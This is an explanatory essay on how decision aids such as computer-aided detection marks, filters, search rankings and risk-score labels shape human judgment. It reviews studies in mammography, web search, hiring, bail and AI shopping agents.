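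With the arrow, people were right 89 per cent of the time when the cue was correct and 13 per cent when it was wrong. Another aid showed a picture of the target throughout the search but not its location, and accuracy with this aid fell from 80 to 43 per cent when it was wrong. People with no aid were right about 65 per cent of the time, so poor memory for the target explains only some of the errors with the arrow. People were slower with the picture than with no aid, but they could compare it with the model in front of them. Each person saw a wrong arrow only twice, so the exact percentages are uncertain, though the gap between the two aids is large.

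Highlighting also changes how people judge medical images. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) trained 40 people with no medical background to recognise a few cancers and benign masses, which the experimenters had inserted into real mammograms. When there was a mass, a red box marked it 60 per cent of the time, marked the wrong place 20 per cent of the time, and was absent the other 20 per cent.

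People missed the most masses when a box marked the wrong part of the mammogram. The box could have affected where they looked, how they judged what they saw, or both. Boxes on mammograms with no mass also led people to report masses that were not there, which cannot be explained by their searching too little outside the box. Participants who did find a cancer outside a wrongly placed box were also more likely to call it benign, so the box affected their judgment even after they had found the mass.

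### Cancers that the software failed to mark

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on medical images. A British trial of one such program, with 50 professional mammogram readers, found no significant effect on how many cancers they caught or how many healthy women they recalled for further tests. But the trial included few cancers that the software had missed. For *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer. The software had correctly marked only ten of the cancers.

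Twenty readers from the trial judged these cases with the software's marks. They did so badly that the researchers checked whether the cases were simply hard by recruiting 19 other readers to judge them without marks.

| Cases | Correct decisions with marks | Correct decisions without marks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers, marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
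| 9 cancers, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Many of the cases were hard, and experienced readers thought that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Even with those six excluded, readers judged the unmarked cancers correctly 33 per cent of the time with the marking aid and 54 per cent of the time without it.

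The comparison is weaker than these gaps suggest, because readers were not randomly assigned to have the marks. Readers with marks did worse even on correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped. That difference was not statistically significant, but it may mean that these readers were already less inclined to recall patients. If that inclination alone made them do about nine points worse on every kind of cancer, the absence of marks would account for 16 of the 25 points lost on unmarked cancers.

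Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of what changed. Overall, readers with marks recalled 52 per cent of the women with cancer and 10 per cent of the healthy women. Readers without marks recalled 68 and 14 per cent. These averages give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.3 with marks and 1.5 without, and a threshold (c) of about 0.6 with marks and 0.3 without. The readers with marks were a little worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, and they required noticeably more evidence before recalling anyone.

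This pattern fits one explanation that Alberdi and colleagues propose, which is that readers saw an ambiguous shadow, took the absence of a mark as reassurance and decided not to recall the patient. The other explanation is early quitting, in which readers search an unmarked image less carefully. Readers were told to study the films in the normal way before looking at the marks, which should have prevented early quitting if they obeyed. The researchers could not rule out either explanation, and both may be right.

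Readers who have learned how far to trust a machine can still be misled when its performance changes. Treating an unmarked image as reassuring had been sensible during the original trial, when only one or two of the 7 to 13 unmarked cases in each set contained cancer. In the new set, 9 of 27 did. The researchers had disguised the change, and four of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards thought the software was missing the same proportion of cancers as before.

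### Warnings about wrong marks

Kunar and Watson ran three experiments to test whether warning people that marks can be wrong stops them from relying on the marks too heavily. In the first, half the participants read that the marks greatly help people find cancers, and the other half read that the marks could cause them to miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The difference in wording had no detectable effect.

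In the second experiment, with 40 new participants, the messages were much stronger. One group was told that the marks had accurately predicted where cancers were, and to use them. The other was told that the marks were often wrong, and to ignore them. When a mark was wrong, the second group missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms. When a mark was right, they did not miss significantly more cancers, probably because a red box attracts attention even from someone trying to ignore it. That is probably also why wrong marks still did some harm.

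Every group received a message, so the encouragement to use the marks may explain part of the difference. The third experiment also reduced the share of images with cancer from half to a tenth, which is closer to real screening but still far too high. In that experiment, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not missed cancers. A hospital that told its radiologists to ignore the marks would also have to justify buying the software.

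### When marks help more than they harm

Marks can make people miss some targets and still be worth having. Take an invented example, in which a reader finds 80 per cent of targets unaided, 95 per cent of those that an aid marks and 60 per cent of those it leaves unmarked. If the aid marks a share s of all targets, the reader will find

0.95s + 0.60(1 − s)

of them. This is more than 0.80 only if s is greater than 0.20/0.35, or about 57 per cent. The general rule is

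s > (U − N) / (M − N)

where U is the share found unaided, M the share of marked targets found and N the share of unmarked targets found.

The figures for reliable marks in the experiment with Ts and Ls give a break-even point of about 45 per cent. When there was a target, those marks were right 75 per cent of the time, well above that point. Using the same figures to judge a much worse system would be misleading, because N changes as people learn what to trust. People given unreliable marks found almost as many unmarked targets as people with no aid, so even marks that were right only 25 per cent of the time did no overall harm.

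The break-even point is also based on all targets being equally important. If the aid in the invented example marks 90 of 100 targets, the reader finds 91.5 on average instead of 80, but only six of the ten unmarked targets instead of eight. Gaining 13.5 marked targets and losing two unmarked ones would be a net loss if each unmarked target mattered seven times as much as a marked one, as a nuclear device beside a tank might well.

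Marked and unmarked targets are also unlikely to be equally hard to find. Moher and colleagues point out that software may fail on the same images that people find difficult. Suppose the aid marks 60 of 100 targets, and an unaided reader would find 88 per cent of those 60 but only 68 per cent of the other 40, or 80 targets in all. If the aid raises the rate for marked targets to 95 per cent and lowers the rate for unmarked ones by 20 percentage points, the reader will find about 76. The aid now does harm, even though it marks more than 57 per cent of targets. A full assessment would also have to count false alarms.

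The same arithmetic applies to deliberate steering. Someone who controls which items are marked can make people more likely to overlook one by leaving it unmarked, without hiding or misdescribing it. In the invented example, this lowers the item's chance of being found from 80 to 60 per cent.

### Newer radiology software

In an earlier evaluation, the software used in the British studies placed an average of about two marks on each case, so readers had to dismiss most of its marks. Newer systems for screening mammograms are approaching the performance of radiologists, according to *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025). A system that marks more of the cancers is more likely to pass the break-even point. But readers who learn to trust it will probably search less beyond its marks. Patients as a whole could benefit, while readers become less likely to find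 the cancers that the system fails to mark.

Many newer systems also score how likely an image is to show cancer. A system can correctly give a high score to a mammogram with cancer but mark the wrong place. A test of the scores alone would count that as a success, but a radiologist might examine the marked area, find nothing and dismiss the warning. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) checks for this error by comparing the position of the marks with the confirmed position of the cancer.

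Correct marks can also lead people to miss other findings. In a hypothetical case from *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026), an AI system marks a suspicious lesion in the left breast that had already been reported on an ultrasound. The radiologist examines it and, satisfied with having found it, stops searching and misses a cluster of suspicious calcium deposits in the right breast. The case illustrates the danger but doesn't show how often it happens.

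Researchers know more about how these systems affect accuracy and reading time than about how they affect the search. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026) makes this point about chest X-rays, and warns that showing marks from the start may change how a radiologist searches. Eye tracking can measure how soon a radiologist looks at a nodule, for how long, and how much of the image they cover. Such data could separate the two effects that the mammography study could not. A radiologist who missed a nodule because their eyes never reached it stopped too soon or looked in the wrong places, whereas one who looked at it for two seconds and moved on probably misjudged it.

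### What a filter removes

All these people could still have found the unmarked target. In the invented example, the reader has a 60 per cent chance of finding an unmarked target, but no chance of finding one that a filter has removed. Even if the reader finds 95 per cent of the targets that remain, the filter has to keep more than about 84 per cent of all targets (80/95) to improve on the 80 per cent the reader finds without aid. Warnings are also less useful with a filter, because a person who distrusts it can't search the screen for what it removed.

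People usually install filters for a good reason, such as too many false alarms. In August 1997 a Korean Air jet flew into a hill a few miles short of the runway at Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The controllers had software that compared each aircraft's altitude with the terrain and alerted them if the aircraft was too low. Because of nuisance alerts, the Federal Aviation Administration had suppressed the warnings within 54 nautical miles of the radar, which was almost the whole area the software monitored. In its accident report, the US National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the crew but listed the suppressed warnings as a contributing factor.

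The filter had removed only the alert, so controllers could still have read the aircraft's altitude on the radar. But nothing prompted them to check, and the missing alert looked the same whether an aircraft was safe or the software was suppressing the warning. Other filters remove the underlying records as well. When software rejects job applications before a manager opens them, for example, the manager doesn't have the applications to check.

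People can find out what such a filter has removed only by looking somewhere other than the display. An organisation could have someone check a random sample of the rejected items, but the sample has to be large enough. Suppose a program screens out 10,000 documents, of which 100 (1 per cent) are relevant. A random sample of 50 would contain no relevant documents about 60 per cent of the time, and the filter would appear to be working perfectly. With a sample of 300, the chance of finding none falls to about 5 per cent.

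## How ranking decides which options get examined

Whoever orders a list of job applications, hotels or web pages strongly influences which ones people examine. Ranking, unlike filtering, leaves every item on the list, and people may open them in any order. But most people start at the top and stop when they run out of time or find something good enough.

### The position model

Search engineers have a practical reason to study this. They want to learn from clicks which pages people find useful, but a page at the top of the list gets many of its clicks just for being there. *Micro-Browsing Models for Search Snippets* (2018) credits Richardson and colleagues with the idea behind the usual solution, which is that people click a result only if they both examine it and find it relevant. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, give the standard formula:

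P(click) = θₖ × ζ

Here θₖ, the chance that someone examines position k, depends only on the position, while ζ, the chance that the item appeals to them once examined, depends only on the item and what they are searching for.

Suppose that people examine the first position 90 per cent of the time and the tenth 20 per cent of the time. Hotel A appeals to 60 per cent of those who examine it, and hotel B to 30 per cent. With A first and B tenth, A gets 54 clicks from every 100 people and B gets 6. If the hotels swap places, B gets 27 clicks and A gets 12. The less appealing hotel now gets more than twice as many clicks, only because of its position. Software that ranked hotels by clicks alone would keep B first.

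Dividing A's 12 per cent click rate by the 20 per cent chance of examination recovers its true appeal of 60 per cent. But a click log doesn't record what people examined, and Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis point out that many combinations of θ and ζ can fit the same clicks. Showing some people the items in random order is one way to separate the two.

Response rates at different positions are hard to interpret unless the order is random. In the shopping data used in *Contextual Visual Distinctiveness in Online Product Search* (2026), people clicked 16.5 per cent of products in first position and 4.0 per cent of those in tenth, but the shop had probably put the more relevant products first. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) gives the same warning about its data from a site for short-term work, where the rate at which people marked an item as a favourite fell by about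 ten percentage points between positions 1 and 16.

The simple model can also be wrong about how people behave. They may like an item better because the software ranked it highly, which researchers call **trust bias**. Or, as cascade models assume, they may work down from the top and stop once they are satisfied, so the chance that they examine the fifth item depends on the first four. The difference matters for the safeguard because people who examine everything are immune to the order if the simple model is right, but not if they have trust bias.

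### Reordering Google's results

Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), in *In Google we trust*, tracked students' eye movements during ten search tasks. One group saw Google's results in their original order, another saw the top two swapped, and a third saw all ten reversed. The students favoured links near the top even when the descriptions there were less relevant. Those who saw the worse orderings examined the results more carefully but still succeeded less often. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, similarly found that when the right answer was low on the page, people searched for longer and found it less often.

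Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 students in Germany (*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*). Reversing the results raised the average time spent on the results page from 16.5 to 37.6 seconds. Google's top result drew about 80 per cent of first clicks when shown first, 55 per cent when shown second and 50 per cent when shown last. By looking longer, the students therefore made up for much of the effect of the reversal, but not all of it.

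Schultheiß and colleagues concluded that position had more influence than relevance on where students looked, while relevance had more influence on what they clicked. This is roughly what the position model predicts. But the students rated each result's relevance after the task, when they had already visited some of the pages, so their ratings may partly reflect their clicks. Each group also had only about eight people, and most of the students were studying library science or a related subject, which may have made them unusually good at searching.

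### Hotels in random order

Far better evidence comes from Expedia, a travel site that showed some customers hotels in its usual order and others in random order. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) analysed 166,036 of these searches, 31 per cent of them randomly ordered. When the order was random, customers clicked hotels in the top five positions about 6 percentage points more often than similar hotels below position 20.

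Once a customer had clicked on a hotel, though, its position had no detectable effect on whether they booked it. The estimated difference in bookings per click between the top five positions and those below the twentieth was 0.01 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about −0.5 to +0.6), compared with an average booking rate of 6.7 per cent. In Expedia's usual order, high-ranked hotels also got more bookings per click, which Ursu attributes to the site putting the most relevant hotels first.

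The finding weakens the case for relying on the final choice as a safeguard. These customers seem to have judged each hotel they opened without regard to its rank, as a careful decision-maker should. Higher-ranked hotels still got more bookings overall because more people opened them.

Ursu also tested why people click near the top. Expedia reserved certain positions for advertisements offering an unnamed hotel at a discount. Each advertisement pushed the next hotel down a line without changing its rank among the hotels, so customers had no reason to think worse of that hotel. They still clicked on it less often, which suggests that the extra effort of reaching a lower line was enough to put them off. The 2018 published version of *The Power of Rankings* puts the average effect of position at $1.92. The dissertation had estimated $2.64, and earlier research without random ordering had produced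 estimates as high as $35.

The data include only searches with at least one click, and Expedia included a disproportionate number that ended in a booking. Also, someone who clicks the twenty-fifth hotel has probably seen something they particularly like, which would raise bookings per click near the bottom and could mask a tendency to trust hotels near the top. Ursu's result therefore supports the position model but doesn't rule out trust bias.

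In Ursu's simulations, ordering hotels by their estimated value to the customer nearly doubled the benefit customers got from the site and raised bookings by at least 2.55 per cent. But travel sites earn commissions, which can range from 10 to 25 per cent for hotels. A site that put the hotels paying the highest commission first would be deliberately steering customers, even if it showed accurate prices, photographs and reviews for every hotel.

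### Search order and undecided voters

In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments on whether a biased order of search results could change people's voting intentions. *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023) reprints the paper as part of written testimony to the US Senate. For each of the first three experiments, the researchers recruited 102 people in San Diego and asked them to choose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election. Participants read short biographies, stated a preference, used an imitation search engine for up to 15 minutes, then stated a preference again.

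Everyone had access to the same 30 web pages. One group saw those favouring Gillard first, another saw those favouring Abbott first, and a third saw a balanced order. In two of the experiments, the researchers disguised the bias by moving one page that favoured the other candidate near the top. They then repeated the most heavily disguised version online with 2,100 Americans. The table shows how many of the 700 people in each online group chose Gillard.

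| Order of the 30 pages | Chose Gillard before searching | Chose Gillard after searching |
|---|---|---|
| Gillard's best pages first | 317 (45%) | 489 (70%) |
| Balanced | 333 (48%) | 377 (54%) |
| Abbott's best pages first | 316 (45%) | 228 (33%) |

Reversing the order changed support for Gillard by 37 percentage points. Compared with the balanced order, one biased order raised her support by 16 points and the other lowered it by 21. Because the groups were assigned at random and only the order differed, these differences directly measure how much the ranking influenced support.

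Epstein and Robertson reported their results differently, as what they called vote manipulation power. This is the percentage increase, after the search, in the number of people in both biased groups who chose the favoured candidate. It was 48, 63 and 37 per cent in the three San Diego experiments and 37 per cent in the fourth, which was online. In the fifth, with 2,150 undecided voters during India's 2014 general election, it was 10.6 per cent.

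Zweig objects in *Watching the watchers* that this measure adds together the gains of opposing candidates, although a real manipulator could favour only one. The online figure of 37 per cent comes from a net gain of 260 people out of 1,400, or 19 per cent of participants. But in a two-way race, each person who switches changes the gap between the candidates by two votes, so 37 points is about right as the change in the margin. This reasoning does not hold for India, where there were three candidates. Zweig calculates that the favoured candidates there gained between 2 and 4 per cent of all participants. The Indian study also had no comparison group that saw a balanced order.

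Zweig also criticises two widely quoted figures. The claim that biased rankings can shift 20 per cent or more of undecided voters depends on removing 56 Indian participants who moved away from the favoured candidate. The 80 per cent figure comes from one subgroup, moderate Republicans in the American online experiment, and anyone who examines enough subgroups will find a few extreme results by chance.

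Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) replicated the effect with 3,600 people in 39 countries in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, which also tested remedies such as alerts. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, tested topics other than elections. The number of people holding the favoured opinion rose by 25 per cent for artificial intelligence (from 124 to 155 of 246 people, or 13 percentage points), 31 per cent for fracking and 18 per cent for whether people are born gay. Epstein led both projects, so they are weaker confirmation than replications by an independent group would be.

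These findings are limited as evidence about real elections. The Americans had no stake in who governed Australia and knew almost nothing about the candidates, so almost any information could have swayed them. They stated their intentions minutes after a single search, with no campaign, friends or rival news sources to counter its influence. The Indian experiment was more realistic and found a much smaller effect, but it also measured only intentions, and nobody knows how long the changes lasted or whether they affected any votes. A shift of a few per cent could still decide a close election if it lasted.

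Most participants gave no sign of noticing the bias. In the online experiment, only 120 of the 1,400 people who saw a biased order showed that they had noticed, and they moved at least as far towards the favoured candidate as the rest. To avoid planting the idea of bias, the researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings had bothered people, so they probably missed some who had noticed the bias but didn't mind it.

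### Two hundred applications and time to read twenty

People choosing a hotel can keep scrolling, but at work there is often a fixed limit on how much anyone can read. Suppose a manager has 200 applications for five jobs and time to read 20. Software ranks all 200, and the manager reads the top 20 and chooses five people. The software never recommends rejecting anyone, and the manager makes the final choice, yet 180 of the 195 unsuccessful applicants (92 per cent) miss out without anyone reading their applications.

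The manager has time to read only 20 of the 200 applications, so 180 would go unread whatever their order. The ranking determines which 180, and its influence depends on how much a different ranking would change which five people are hired. The 92 per cent is easy to misread as a measure of that influence.

Two rankings of job applicants can be equally defensible, one giving more weight to experience and the other to qualifications. Suppose their top 20s have eight applicants in common, and a manager reads only the top 20 applications and hires five people. If the manager's choices under the first ranking are spread evenly over its top 20, an average of two will be among those eight. Under the second ranking, the manager would never read the other three applications. The designer's choice of ranking therefore changes who gets at least three of the five jobs, on average, even though the manager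 applies the same standards and the facts about the applicants are the same.

The ranking also limits how well the manager can do. If each of the five best applicants has a 60 per cent chance of reaching the top 20, a manager who reads only those 20 with perfect judgment will hire three of the five on average, and will miss the other two because their applications went unread. This is still far better than reading 20 applications at random, which would turn up an average of only 0.5 of the five best. The tool's influence alone is therefore a poor reason to give it up.

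### Rankings at work

Hospitals use ranked worklists too, but radiologists eventually read every scan. The order therefore affects when patients get a diagnosis, and only indirectly what it is. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) examined software that moves scans with a suspected blood clot in the lungs to the front of the queue. During working hours, the average time to a report fell from 68.9 minutes before the hospital introduced the software to 46.7 minutes afterwards. Outside working hours, it barely changed, from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes. One likely reason is that reordering saves little time when few scans are waiting. The study compared two periods, so other changes at the hospital may account for some of the improvement.

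Reordering a worklist seems to matter more than adding an alert. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review of 38 studies in which software that reordered the worklist cut turnaround time by 43.7 per cent, while software that only displayed a notification cut it by 7.6 per cent. The comparison is between different studies, and it doesn't completely isolate the effect of order, because radiologists can also infer from a scan's move to the front that the software flagged it as suspicious.

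When triage software moves some patients forward, others wait longer. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) models queues in which every scan the software classifies as negative goes into the low-priority group. Suppose each scan takes six minutes to read and a patient with a clot is second in line. Reading in order of arrival, the radiologist would reach that patient after six minutes. If the software misses the clot and flags three patients further back, the wait becomes 24 minutes. The software's error has then harmed the patient before the radiologist has judged the scan.

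Recent studies of hiring have mostly tested stronger influences than the order in which candidates appear. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examines recruiters at the job site Jobindex, where software explicitly recommends a list of candidates before the recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters can skip the list, and no one randomly assigned jobs to be filled with or without it, so the jobs for which recruiters skipped it may have differed in other ways.

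In *Better Together* (2025), recruiters who saw a report on an AI-conducted interview shortlisted candidates who were more likely to pass a later interview with a manager. The managers did not know how the candidates had been selected. The first of the paper's two experiments tested the value of extra information, and the second used the AI interview as a filter. Both results are encouraging for shortlist quality, but neither shows the effect of changing only the order of candidates while keeping the information the same.

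The same difficulty arises in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, which compares an ordinary queue of chest X-rays with a ranked one that also came with draft reports.

### Longer lists and more careful readers

One response to the problem is to give people a longer shortlist. A longer list is more likely to include what the person wants but takes more effort to go through. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models this trade-off for shopping assistants that make explicit recommendations. The best length depends on how much the assistant doesn't know about the shopper's preferences. If a shopper leaves three features open and each comes in three versions, covering every combination takes 27 products. If the shopper specifies two of the features,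 three products are enough.

By the same reasoning, a manager who has told the software little about a job should want a long shortlist. But the model assumes the software is trying to help. Software with a different aim could fill a long list with weak alternatives to the candidate it favours.

The gains from reading further down the list also tend to shrink. Suppose each of the five best applicants has a 60 per cent chance of being in the top 20, rising to 80 per cent for the top 40 and 90 per cent for the top 60. On average, reading the second 20 applicants then adds one of the five best, and reading the third 20 adds half of one. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (2025) suggests that better software may not solve the problem for employers. In its model of firms choosing from a ranked list of candidates, a more accurate ranking can lead to worse outcomes.

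Extra time helps only if people use it to look further down the list. A manager who stops after finding five acceptable applicants, when 40 per cent are acceptable, will read 12 or 13 applications on average, so doubling the time available would change almost nothing. The students who saw Google's results in reverse did look further, but they could tell at once when they hadn't found what they were looking for, such as a zoo's home page. A manager who has read twenty decent applications has no way of knowing that a better one is in position 21.

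The order of information may influence people even when they read all of it. *First Impressions* (2026) tested order alone by showing people an AI summary either before or after customers' reviews of a product. The summary had more influence on their attitudes and intention to buy when they saw it first. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

Position also affects what AI systems choose when they shop on people's behalf. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, gave three AI models a page with eight products in two rows of four, and randomised the products' positions separately from their prices, ratings and labels. All three models favoured the top row. For two otherwise identical products in the same column, the odds of choosing the upper one were about 3.4 to 1 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.8 to 1 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 to 1 for Gemini 2.5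 Flash.

Each model received all eight products in a single image, so a lack of time or screen space cannot explain the results. Telling the models to ignore position made no significant difference. Newer models have since replaced these and may prefer different positions. One update to Gemini during the research switched its preference from the bottom row to the top.

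## How scores, labels and thresholds frame a case

Ranking affects which files people open. When a judge, doctor or social worker opens one, the first thing they see may be a score or a coloured label. The software usually calculates a probability first, such as an 18 per cent chance that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial. The judge may see that estimate only as "high risk" in red letters.

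### From a probability to a label

Here is how that might happen to an invented defendant in a county that calls anyone above 15 per cent "high risk".

| Stage | Result | Information lost | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 18% | How uncertain the estimate is, and whether a missed hearing or a new arrest is more likely | Developers, who decide what to predict |
| Score | 8 out of 10 | The probability itself | Developers, who design the scale |
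| Category | Top band of three | The difference between a risk of 18% and one of 60% | Officials or developers, who set the cut-offs |
| Label | "High risk" | The fact that most such defendants cause no trouble | Whoever words the report |
| Screen | Red banner | Any sense that the label was a close call | Interface designers |

If the county's cut-off were 20 per cent, the same defendant would be "medium risk". Suppose 150 of the county's 1,000 defendants have a risk above 20 per cent, with an average of 30 per cent, and another 150 have a risk between 15 and 20 per cent, with an average of 17 per cent. Lowering the cut-off from 20 to 15 per cent doubles the number of "high risk" defendants and reduces their average risk from 30 to 23.5 per cent. A judge who kept treating the label the same way would start jailing people they used to release. The choice of cut-off would have steered those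 decisions, even though the defendants and the software's estimates had not changed.

Legislators sometimes set the cut-off. *The Effect of Adjusted Actuarial Risk Assessment on Mock-Jurors' Decisions* (Scurich and Krauss, 2013) notes that Virginia requires evaluators to use a particular scoring tool when the state seeks to confine sex offenders after their sentences, and sends offenders who score above a certain level for further evaluation. Private scores can matter as much. The EU's highest court has treated a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA as a decision in itself when lenders rely on it heavily.

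Even a score with no label can mislead. In Douglas County, Colorado, child-welfare staff saw a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. Scores below 9 meant a chance of less than 5 per cent, and even the top score meant only 35 per cent. The screen showed these percentages too, but *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found that staff discussed only the score. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called mid-scale scores useless. The scores ranked families by risk, and a family in the middle of the ranking was very unlikely to lose a child, not 50 per cent likely.

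Verbal categories are even vaguer. In *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, people who were told only that a defendant was a "medium risk" severely overestimated the chance of violence. But their decisions on sentencing and release did not differ from those of other participants, so a misleading label may distort what people believe without changing what they do. *Risky Business* reports that researchers generally want risk assessments to give more detail than a yes or no. The law often requires a yes-or-no decision, so someone has to convert that detail into an answer. If the software has already done so, the judge may not notice that the conversion involved a choice.

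### The same risk in different words

A designer who reports the probability itself still has to decide how to express it. Scurich and John (2011), in *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions*, asked people whether to confine someone who might become violent. People generally chose confinement when told there was a 26 per cent chance of violence, but release when told there was a 74 per cent chance of no violence. The effect was strongest for moderate risks, where the decision could most easily go either way.

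Professionals respond to wording too. *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000) found that clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital if they read that 20 out of 100 such patients would be violent than if they read that violence was 20 per cent likely. *Communicating Violence Risk* gives the usual explanation, that people find it easier to picture twenty violent patients than a percentage. Slovic and colleagues also found that clinicians' own estimates of risk were lower when the answer scale offered more small probabilities to choose from.

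A human expert can also reframe a score. Scurich and Krauss had mock jurors decide whether to confine a sex offender after hearing from an expert who had adjusted a scoring tool's result. Jurors were more likely to confine the offender when the expert raised the estimate, even though the expert gave no reason for the change, but they were no less likely to do so when the expert lowered it. In the appeal cases that Scurich and Krauss reviewed, experts almost always adjusted the score, and always upwards. Their paper also cites a study of 100 real assessments in which clinicians adjusted nearly a third of the scores and made the predictions less accurate. Putting a person between the software and the decision-maker may therefore add a new source of steering.

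*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested the wording of messages from cancer-detection software. In four experiments, 152 people without medical training each judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software displayed a message beside the image instead of marking a place on it. The software flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images.

| Experiment | Message on flagged images | Message on other images |
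|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Only 20 of the 110 flagged images (18 per cent) contained a cancer, so both messages on them were exaggerations. Participants knew that the software could be wrong, but they didn't know how often.

People required less evidence to report a cancer on images the software had flagged than on the others. Much of this was sensible, because a cancer was more than three times as likely on a flagged image. If sensitivity (d′) were 2 and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the best threshold (c) would be about 0.75 for flagged images and 1.44 for the rest. But although the software was equally accurate in all four experiments, the gap between people's thresholds was wider when the message read "present" instead of "likely", and when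 every image had a message.

The more emphatic wording may also have an advantage. People missed the fewest cancers in the first experiment, which showed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and no message on the others, and they raised no more false alarms than in the other experiments. Patterson and Kunar recommend testing that version with medical staff. Their evidence is tentative because a different group of 36 to 39 people saw each version. In the second experiment, people also missed more cancers on flagged images than on unflagged ones, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain. Still, a hospital might have to choose between a message that states the odds accurately and one that helps staff find more cancers.

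Risk labels seem to have little effect on some decisions. In *Justice at Risk?*, an experiment from 2025, 368 students judged whether a defendant was guilty of assault. A prediction of future violence should not affect that judgement. The conviction rate was 79.3 per cent among those told the defendant was high risk, 70.2 per cent among those told the defendant was low risk and 73.2 per cent among those told nothing about risk. The differences were not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap between the high-risk and low-risk groups runs from about −2 to +20 percentage points. *'He seems odd'* (2021) cites earlier research in which real and mock jurors gave little weight to risk estimates when deciding whether to confine sex offenders.

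Designers cannot avoid the problem by finding neutral words. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) review the psychology of framing and treat it as an unavoidable part of communication. Showing both the 26 and the 74 per cent on the screen would avoid choosing between them, but one would still have to come first.

### Giving more weight to risk

A bail judge has to weigh the risk that a defendant will commit a new crime against the harm of jailing someone the court has not convicted. Defendants in jail can lose their jobs, and they find it harder to prepare a defence. A risk score describes only the risk. Supporters of such scores generally assume that the scores improve the judge's estimate of the risk without changing how the judge weighs it against the harm.

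Green and Chen tested that assumption in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020). This is difficult because, as with a doctor's evidence threshold, two different changes can produce the same decision. A score might raise an official's estimate of a loan applicant's risk without changing the official's policy, or it might change the policy so that the official refuses applicants at a lower level of risk than before.

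Green and Chen recruited 2,140 Americans online. About half considered whether to release defendants before trial, and the others considered applications for government home-improvement loans. Half of each group saw a computer's estimate of the risk, given in steps of 10 per cent and without advice on what to do. Asking people to estimate the risk might have made them think more about it, so Green and Chen had a quarter of the participants estimate risks and the rest make decisions. They used the average estimate for each case as a measure of how risky the decision-makers thought it was. They calculated this average separately for people who saw the computer's estimate and people who did not. If the computer changed only people's beliefs about risk, those who saw its estimate should have refused release or a loan no more often than the others at the same level of perceived risk.

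The computer's estimate changed how people made decisions as well as what they believed. People who saw it were more reluctant to approve loans at every level of perceived risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3 per cent. In the bail cases, their decisions became more sensitive to increases in risk, and the racial disparity in detention grew by 1.9 per cent. Green and Chen calculated both figures by simulating what would have happened if people's predictions had changed but their way of deciding had not.

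The loan result is more convincing than the bail result. People who saw no computer estimate probably disagreed more about how risky each defendant was, so the average was a poor guide to what any one of them believed. That alone would make their decisions look less sensitive to risk. If the computer's estimate brought people's beliefs closer together, perceived risk and detention would look more strongly linked even if nobody cared more about risk than before. This could account for much of the bail result, but it doesn't easily explain why people refused more loans at every level of risk.

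The participants were also members of the public, and their decisions affected no real loans or defendants. Green and Chen point out that judges and financial professionals have many of the same biases, but nobody has run the same test on officials at work. If officials responded the same way, a government could cut its lending without anyone voting to, and auditors checking the software's accuracy would find nothing wrong.

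### Who takes the blame for a mistake

The software in that experiment gave no advice, but many courts attach a recommendation to the score. Kentucky did so in 2011, when a new law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, though judges could depart from it if they gave a reason. Judges therefore received a recommendation of leniency for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off, but not for almost identical defendants just above it. The risk categories were older than the law, so the score gave judges the same information before and after it took effect. If a gap in how judges treated the two groups opened only when the law took effect, the recommendation is the likely cause.

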